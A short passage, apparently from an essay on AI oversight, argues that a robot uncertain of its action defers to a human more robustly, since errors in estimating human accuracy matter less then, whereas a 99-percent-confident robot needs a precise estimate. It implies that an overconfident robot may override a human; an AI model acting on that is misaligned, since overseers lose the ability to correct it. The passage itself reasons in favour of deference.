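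Some errors in that model do less harm when the robot is uncertain. A robot that is 60 percent sure of its action should defer to anyone who is right more than 60 percent of the time, so it makes the same decision whether it thinks the human is right 70 or 95 percent of the time. A robot that is 99 percent sure has to know whether the human is right 98 or 99.5 percent of the time, and few designers could give it such a precise estimate.
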